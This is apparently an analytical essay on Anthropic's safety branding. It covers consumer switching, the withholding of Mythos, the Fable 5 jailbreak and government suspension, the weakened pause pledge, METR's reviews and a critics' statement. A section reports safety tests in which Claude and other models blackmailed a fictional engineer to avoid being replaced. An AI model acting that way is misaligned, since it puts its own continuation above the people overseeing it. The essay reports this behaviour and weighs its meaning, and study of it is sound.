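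It also means a small loss for OpenAI could be a large gain for Anthropic. Outside estimates of Claude's consumer users in early 2026 ranged from 18 million to 30 million. If 1.5 million people did leave ChatGPT and all of them moved to Claude, Claude's user base would have grown by 5% to 8%.

### What consumers were rewarding

Nothing in either episode suggests that many consumers were paying for protection against catastrophic AI risk. The Super Bowl ads didn't mention that risk. The Pentagon dispute was more closely related to it, since it was partly about autonomous weapons, but it was also about surveillance, a civil liberties issue. Altman's promised amendment dealt with surveillance, presumably because that had upset his customers.

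Opposition to Trump and to OpenAI explains more of the second surge. The QuitGPT boycott started before the Pentagon deal, after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that the organisers claimed 17,000 pledges at that stage. By March 2, the campaign's claims were about a hundred times larger. Even allowing for looser counting, this suggests that the Pentagon deal angered far more people than the donations had. But the two causes had merged by then, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) found people still citing the donations as a reason to leave. It also reported that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines in OpenAI's contract similar to Anthropic's, so a consumer who cared only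 about those limits had less reason to switch than one who admired Anthropic for standing up to the government.

Anger at OpenAI doesn't explain why people picked Claude in particular, because they could have switched to Google's Gemini. Gemini's US downloads rose 9% that weekend, compared with a usual daily gain of 2%. Gemini started with more downloads than Claude, so it may have gained a fair share of the people leaving OpenAI.

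Most of the public probably doesn't distinguish between AI companies on trust. More than half of the viewers in iSpot's test couldn't recall which brand they had just seen, and the mood on X after the Super Bowl was identical for Claude and ChatGPT, though neither is a direct measure of trust. The MediaPost columnist, who cancelled a ChatGPT subscription, thought most consumers don't understand what they are buying when they use AI and have no obvious alternative.

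Freedom from advertising is easier to understand, but people may not value it much. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, users were wary of ads that blur the line between helpful information and paid promotion, but 83% of the 409 surveyed said they would keep using free AI services with ads. These findings are compatible, since people tolerate many free products they don't fully trust.

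OpenAI lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The share who take that offer would be better evidence of how much people mind ads than a survey. An equivalent test for safety would offer people the same assistant at two prices, with outside safety testing only at the higher one. OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but did not explain what those metrics were. By August it had extended the ads to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

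## Publishing alarming findings about one's own models

Labs were publicising the dangers of their own models years before Anthropic began advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in plausible prose, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and by August two young researchers from Brown University had trained their own copy using about $50,000 of computing. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the February announcement. Two years later they helped found Anthropic, which has published far more alarming findings.

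### The blackmail test

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card described a test in which the model resorted to blackmail. Researchers told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

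The researchers designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in a real office. News outlets nevertheless ran headlines saying that Anthropic's new AI turned to blackmail when engineers tried to remove it, and many readers probably never learned that the company and the engineer were invented.

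A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) described a similar test of sixteen models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The behaviour was common across the industry, but the public had first heard of it as a fault in Claude because Anthropic had looked for it and published the result.

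There is no sign that Anthropic lost customers over the finding. Its share of API spending kept growing that year, though some buyers may have disliked the finding and still chosen Claude for its coding.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system exposed Anthropic's draft announcement of its next model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about models that exploit software flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". On April 7 Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

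Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

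Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations so that they could repair their software before other labs built something similar. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, many of them in power, water and health care, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

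Anthropic went two months without selling its best model to the public, and nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, about 2% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, because it valued them at its own selling prices. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote, so the programme also gave large banks a free trial. Anthropic was short of computing power that spring and might have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone anyway.

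### Who gained from the warning

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks to make sure they were preparing for models like Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the chiefs of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America were among those summoned. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday, and the Bank of England planned one. In the same week that the Treasury and the Fed were repeating Anthropic's warnings, an appeals court left in place the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

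Executives began to want access to Mythos. Nikesh Arora, who heads the security company Palo Alto Networks, said he had tried for eight years to interest chief executives in cybersecurity, and that "Dario did a phenomenal job by having Mythos". In Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*, Arora adds that chief executives all now want to know how to get the model and test their own systems.

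Much of the new spending went to security companies, though investors had at first expected them to suffer. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5% on March 27, after reports of the leaked draft (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). In May they rose 64% and 57%, the best month ever for each stock. An analyst quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought people had realised that Mythos could increase demand for security.

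Both companies were Glasswing partners, but membership doesn't explain the rally. Fortinet, which wasn't a launch partner, had gained 54% by May 21, more than either company (Webull, 2026). Investors were also enthusiastic about AI winners in general. CrowdStrike then fell 7% on June 4 because its forecasts disappointed investors, even though its chief executive reported "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries" after Glasswing's launch (Shah, S and Singh, 2026).

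It is less clear whether Anthropic itself sold more. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reported that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the first, and credited demand for coding first and Mythos second. Direct sales of Mythos Preview were probably small, because few organisations had it and many of those were using free credits. The publicity could have helped sell other Claude models, but Anthropic's monthly gains in paid adoption on Ramp shrank that spring.

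### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's approach to Mythos "fear-based marketing". The argument is that a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's power, that withholding it stops sceptics from checking the claim, and that the resulting fear helps to sell protection. Anthropic did launch a security service that spring, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. However, Altman's company competes directly with Anthropic and faced a similar charge over GPT-2.

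People with less at stake also had doubts. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Marcus, quotes a commentator who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the model and Anthropic hadn't made clear how much humans had helped it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had made a video about the danger, later estimated a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

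*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding software flaws from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. An attacker needs both. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

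Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that they were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, which no other model had completed in any attempt, in three out of ten attempts.

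The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had also funded up to $100 million of searching by its partners, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. The best counterexample is curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

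The review therefore supports about half of Anthropic's claim, the more frightening half. It doesn't rule out that the announcement was also marketing, because a true warning can still sell a product. Thompson sympathizes with the cynics, but he found Fable, the public version of Mythos, so impressive that he thinks the cautious release was justified. He also understands why they ask why Anthropic released Fable at all, two months after calling Mythos too dangerous for the public. His answer is partly that labs lose billions of dollars developing models that cheaper competitors soon imitate, so Anthropic can't afford to leave its best work unsold for long.

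### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but it had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous). A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it and other developers "have yet to develop" the safeguards needed for such a release. It later said that it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Either the earlier statement was out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company released Fable 5 without the safeguards it had said were needed.

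Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and Amazon reported it to the government on the evening of June 11. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials. The officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the company declined. On the evening of Friday, June 12, the government placed both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

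Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no capability that other public models lacked. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access.

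The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce and thought open hostility could have endangered Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

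The suspension didn't noticeably reduce Anthropic's sales. The company had expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and took in about $11.6 billion, judging by the 45% growth it reported for the third quarter. But the suspension covered only the last 18 days of the second quarter, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

### Did the warnings make the order more likely?

Anthropic's warnings probably made the order easier to justify. In April, months before any jailbreak, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". He was already treating the release as partly the government's decision. After the order, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that ignoring the jailbreak was inconsistent with its claim to put safety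 first. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his argument that a way around a cyberweapon's safeguards is serious almost by definition.

Other labs' models could also do what alarmed Amazon. Anthropic tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and each could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The government restricted none of them, and an administration official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set. The government seems to have reacted to what it believed Fable could do without its safeguards, and Anthropic had done more than anyone to spread that belief.

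However, Epoch AI and the UK institute independently confirmed much of the danger, and US officials could have learned of it from their own tests. The warnings also don't explain why officials acted only after Amazon's call. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since its stake in Anthropic accounted for more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

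Fears about China may also have mattered. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post account of an earlier dispute over Glasswing. In that account, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration believed had ties to China. Anthropic removed it, but officials were furious. The Post's sources were anonymous. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman, and this account makes Amazon's report look less decisive.

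Sacks denied that the order was related to the company's earlier fights with the administration. Even if he is right, a lab on better terms with the White House might have received a quiet request instead of an export order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. So a capable model could attract the government's attention without warnings like Anthropic's, though officials may have been more willing to ask OpenAI after restricting Fable.

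### The lesson from airline advertising

If Altman is right, fear helps Anthropic sell. Gioino argues the opposite, that a company becomes associated with the dangers it names. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might suggest a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the bombing finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

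Her modern example is Anthropic's television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions". It showed a burning house, facial recognition in a crowd and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Gioino expects ordinary viewers to remember a frightening future for which all AI companies, including Anthropic, are to blame. Amodei disagrees and thinks the public dislikes AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

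The comparison with Pan Am is imperfect. Pan Am promised passengers that they were secure, and the bombing made that promise look false. Anthropic warned that models like Mythos could do serious damage, so an attack would partly confirm its warning, although people would still ask why it had built the model. Frightened buyers also have different options. A nervous passenger can take the train, but a bank worried about AI-assisted hackers can't avoid them by refusing to use AI, so it has to buy protection, possibly from Anthropic.

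### Whether silent rivals do better

Other labs' models behaved similarly to Anthropic's in the cases of the blackmail test and the Fable order, but Anthropic got most of the bad publicity in the first case and all of the punishment in the second. A competitor's executive might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look for such behaviour, or to leave it out of the system card. A company is unlikely to get into trouble for staying silent unless an outsider runs the same test.

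The penalty so far has been modest. After the order, the forecasting firm FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, and the company still did so in 2026. Disclosure may have helped Anthropic with recruits and safety-minded investors, whose reactions don't appear in sales figures. The consultant David Linthicum nevertheless told Fortune that Anthropic hurts itself most by fighting the government.

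Airlines had the same problem. They kept safety out of their advertising but still explained the emergency exits on every flight, because the law required every airline to do so. Passengers therefore don't think worse of any one airline for its briefing. If rules required every large lab to run the same tests for dangerous behaviour and publish the results, the most open lab would not look like the most dangerous one. California's SB 53 imposes part of this requirement, but it lets each developer choose its own tests.

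### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Publishing an alarming finding is better evidence of honest reporting when the finding makes the product less appealing to buyers. A model that can break into any browser is frightening but also impressive, and a security team might want to buy it. An office assistant that blackmails engineers has no such appeal. The blackmail result is therefore better evidence of honest reporting than the Mythos announcement, even though it came from an artificial test and the Mythos findings concerned real software.

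An honest warning should also be open to checking. In April, Anthropic couldn't describe most of the flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic would be caught if it had invented a flaw or changed the description afterwards. The hashes can't show how much human help the model had or whether older models would have found the same flaws, which is why outside tests like Epoch AI's matter.

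How a company acts when its own warning causes it trouble is also revealing. In June Anthropic argued that Fable's jailbreak was minor, as any company in its position would have. But in the same statement, on the night the government shut down its best product, Anthropic repeated that governments should have the power to block unsafe models, provided the process was fair, transparent and based on technical facts. A company that had talked about danger only to attract customers would have had good reason to drop that position.

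Finally, a warning can include a dated prediction. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Arora has already said that open-source models can compete with Mythos, though he sells protection against them. Epoch AI's index is a more neutral check, because it would show whether several other companies' models had matched Mythos Preview's score by June 2027.

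## The weakened pause pledge and the charge of false branding

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had said it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Critics have since accused Anthropic of breaking its word, of being unsafe and of being no safer than its rivals. These charges often appear together, but they need different evidence, because whether a company keeps its promises doesn't establish how safe it is, either in itself or compared with its rivals.

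### How the pledge worked

Anthropic wrote the 2023 policy for dangers that did not exist yet, so it made its commitments conditional. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do.

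Under these conditions, if a model in training was about to reach the ASL-3 threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were still three months from ready, Anthropic would have to pause for three months, whatever OpenAI released in the meantime. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this requirement as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

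The pause pledge was a tying-hands signal of the kind CSET described. Making it required almost nothing of Anthropic, and nobody saw it tested, because the company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it later called reasonable cost.

According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had already loosened other parts of the policy. In October 2024 it allowed six months rather than three between full assessments of a model, though it also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave technical reasons for all of these changes, none of which removed the pledge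 to pause.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | 2023 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training of more powerful models | Delay only under certain conditions about competitors |
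| Aim | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever others do | Recommend the same for the industry and follow a narrower company plan |
| Future safeguards | Required for each safety level | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are not binding |
| Reporting | No regular Risk Reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

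The most likely situation lies between these two, with several labs close together and some less careful than others. In that case the policy doesn't require any delay. When a researcher's resignation brought criticism in September, Anthropic defended itself partly by pointing to the RSP. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the RSP as setting out when to slow development, which fits the old policy better than the new one.

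The new version does add some obligations. A Risk Report must explain why Anthropic thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are already just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved vague. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for any single company to implement alone. The research organisation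 RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

These reasons don't all support dropping the pause. Vague thresholds are a reason to write better tests, and the 2023 policy already required Anthropic to stop if a necessary safeguard was impossible. The decisive reason is competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

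### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's defence is that the danger depends on what all the labs do. If one careful lab stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The lab that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models, and governments and competitors have less reason to listen to it.

Whether a lone pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how the other labs respond, and no leading lab has tried one. In an invented example, a careful lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and each of its three rivals has a 2% chance, for a total of about 7%. Pausing removes the careful lab's 1%. If its customers and engineers then move to the rivals and speed them up, so that each runs a 3% risk, the total rises to about 9%. If the rivals instead feel less pressure and slow down, so that each runs a 1.5% risk, the total falls to about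 4.5%.

Recent events give the defence some support. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials summoned bank chiefs over Mythos because Anthropic had built it. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. A lab that had dropped out of the race in 2024 would probably have been easier to ignore.

However, Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the pledge impressed people because it was supposed to hold when competition made it inconvenient. Every other lab can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will ever pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls this a vicious cycle, in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development becomes a reason to weaken them further.

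Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview also suggests that a leading lab can withstand some delay. The company kept its best model off the public market for two months in spring 2026 and still more than doubled its revenue that quarter. But it delayed selling a model, not training the next one.

### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer. Anthropic also promised stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices.

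Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself under a plan written by the head of the company that is winning the race. A general slowdown might suit the leader by making it harder for others to catch up. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk run companies that were behind Anthropic among business customers, so they would have had reason to reject a plan designed to keep them behind.

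Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1, filed in October, as committing the company to outside evaluators but not to slowing down unless the whole industry does. He also identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that its success depended on AI that builds better AI, after telling the public in September that progress was too fast.

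This is not strictly a contradiction. A rich person can campaign for higher taxes without paying extra in the meantime. But that person would have a harder time claiming to be more generous than other rich people, and a company with a safety brand is claiming to be safer than its competitors.

On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Before February, a dramatic acceleration of AI research was a threshold with required safeguards attached, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It gave up that pledge less than nine months before a threshold of this kind was met. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must have outsiders review its Risk Reports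 if it redacts them heavily, and it has plans for better security, monitoring and testing. It doesn't have to stop unless one of the two conditions about competitors applies.

That month Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The 2023 pledge was a voluntary commitment to do so, but his proposals now rely more on legal requirements.

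### What METR found

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusions about how much AI speeds up the company's research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much about the overall risk.

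The August report caused a more serious disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the policy's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a possibility that the public wording seemed to rule out.

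METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public report therefore understated the acceleration. It's less clear that Anthropic gained anything from this, since it was already letting METR review the report.

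METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR accepted free use of Claude for the project but no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

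This estimate is very uncertain. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's comparison period also differs from the policy's, which is 2018–2024, so its estimate can't directly show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

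Readers can't check much of this themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists which kinds of evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Keeping research methods secret may slow the race, as Anthropic wants, but it also protects the company's lead, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive was behind them.

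### What the access cost Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is some of the better evidence that the company still makes sacrifices for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

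Reviewers had worked under stricter terms shortly before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it did not ask for any redactions. They had seen only the internal Risk Report. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic has no veto, and METR can tell readers when redactions affect its findings.

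METR used this freedom on November 5, publishing its criticism of the August report two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to delay the visit until after the sale. But Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by companies to work with outside evaluators, so it was already expected to give some kind of access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

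### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety led the most prominent attack on the brand, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard.

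Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw danger in a company that believes its own dominance is good for the world.

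They could agree because the statement doesn't say whether AI should advance faster or slower. People who think the danger is real can object that Anthropic is building what it warns about, while those who think it is exaggerated can object that Anthropic uses warnings to gain power over everyone else. Both groups conclude that the brand is misleading. The breadth of the coalition therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not that a thousand people independently judged its models to be dangerous.

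Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Hugging Face was also in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so its interests are mixed.

Ten days later, a spokesperson responded to criticism from the safety movement by telling Nolan that Anthropic had tried to show "that it’s possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remained true to its vision. This answer restates the race-to-the-top argument but does not address the pause pledge.

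### Checking the claims

One charge is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but races to build it first. The company's own documents largely support this, since Amodei's essays give the warning and the S-1 describes the plan to build it. Anthropic would reply that it races because others do and would slow down if they did, which explains the behaviour without denying it.

The accusation that the company uses safety to court investors, employees and the public is plainly true, as the sales material and the opening pages of the S-1 show. It counts against the company only if the safety claims are misleading.

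One charge is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It did weaken them, but not very quietly. It published the new policy, a change log and a long explanation, and the Wall Street Journal, TIME and Business Insider all covered the change. But the explanation never uses the word "pause", and a reader who didn't know the old policy could easily miss what had been removed. The smaller changes of 2024 and 2025 attracted less notice.

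Whether Anthropic broke a promise or withdrew one depends partly on definitions. It had always said it would revise the policy, and it doesn't appear to have trained a model in breach of the pledge while it was in force. But people who joined, funded or defended the company because of the pledge had reason to think it would last until it was needed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the commitment broken, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. If so, the change also made rivals' promises less believable.

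Critics also accused Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation. In October, the press obtained a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Critics objected that the bill overrode too much state law, set its risk thresholds too high and made it too hard for the government to block a model. To block one, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court and support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment.

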